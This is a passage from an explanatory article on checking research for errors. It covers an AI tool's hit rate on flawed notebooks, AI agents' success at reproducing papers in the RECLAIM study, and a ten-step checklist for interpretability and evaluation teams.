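People had labelled the notebooks, while an AI model judged whether the alarms in the papers were correct. The tool was least reliable on the most serious faults, and only five of its 21 alarms about them in the 38 papers (24%) held up. It also found just 18% of the cases in which researchers had repeatedly used the same test data, and none of those in which the training and test data overlapped. But it raised only slightly more than one alarm per file, so checking them all would not take long. A clean report is much weaker evidence, since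 nobody knows how many bugs the tool missed in the papers.

Agents can attempt full reproductions too, but a failure is weak evidence of an error in the paper. In *RECLAIM*, by Salunkhe and colleagues, the best agent reproduced 41% of results when the original code, data and trained model were available. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself and 15% when it had to write the code. Each run cost $12.21 on average, mostly for computing. The study left out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of their price, and stronger agents would probably succeed more often.

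In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the paper's method faithfully and got a different number. Nobody had reproduced the results by hand on the same computers, so the gap could come from errors in some of the papers, chance variation or a mistake by the agent. The most common mistake, in 63 attempts, was to rewrite a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they usually checked the rebuilt part against a published figure before running the full experiment, and human researchers can do the same.

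### A checklist for interpretability and evaluation teams

The checks below are listed roughly from least to most work, though the work varies between projects. A team should decide on its checks before it sees the result, because people who check only surprising results miss the errors that produce expected ones.

1. Run the evaluation with an agent that does nothing and one that answers at random. This would have caught τ-bench's passes for empty replies and VLA-Arena's false falls.
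2. Read 60 random transcripts, including successes, along with exactly what the grader received. This would have caught the unanswered questions in BBQ and could have caught the larger leaks of Claude's reasoning. If the grader should ignore the reasoning, change only that text and see whether the score moves.
3. Rerun everything from a clean copy on a different type of computer. This would have caught the NMR script's dependence on file order.
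4. Give an AI agent the paper and the code, let it run the code, and ask for contradictions. This is how MechEvalAgent found a study that had used only its first 20 examples.
5. Plant a recognisable pattern at one layer and one word, and compare the library's outputs with those of the original model. This would catch a script that reads the wrong layer, and mismatches like those in TransformerLens.
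6. Repeat the analysis without each model, group of tasks or source of data in turn. This would have exposed the influence of Uzbekistan and of New Zealand's single year.
7. Repeat the whole analysis, including preprocessing, on shuffled labels or an untrained network. This could have caught the leaked cancer types in the tumour-microbe data.
8. Grade several correct solutions that different people have written in their own way. This would have caught many of the SWE-bench Verified tests that demanded one particular solution.
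9. Ask a colleague who does not know the result to read the code that selects and recodes the data. This could have caught the line that turned real breast cancer data into "unknown".
10. Have someone recalculate the main result from the written description, without seeing the original code. This is how the sociologists exposed the false divorces, and it could have caught the swapped labels in Chang's conversion program.
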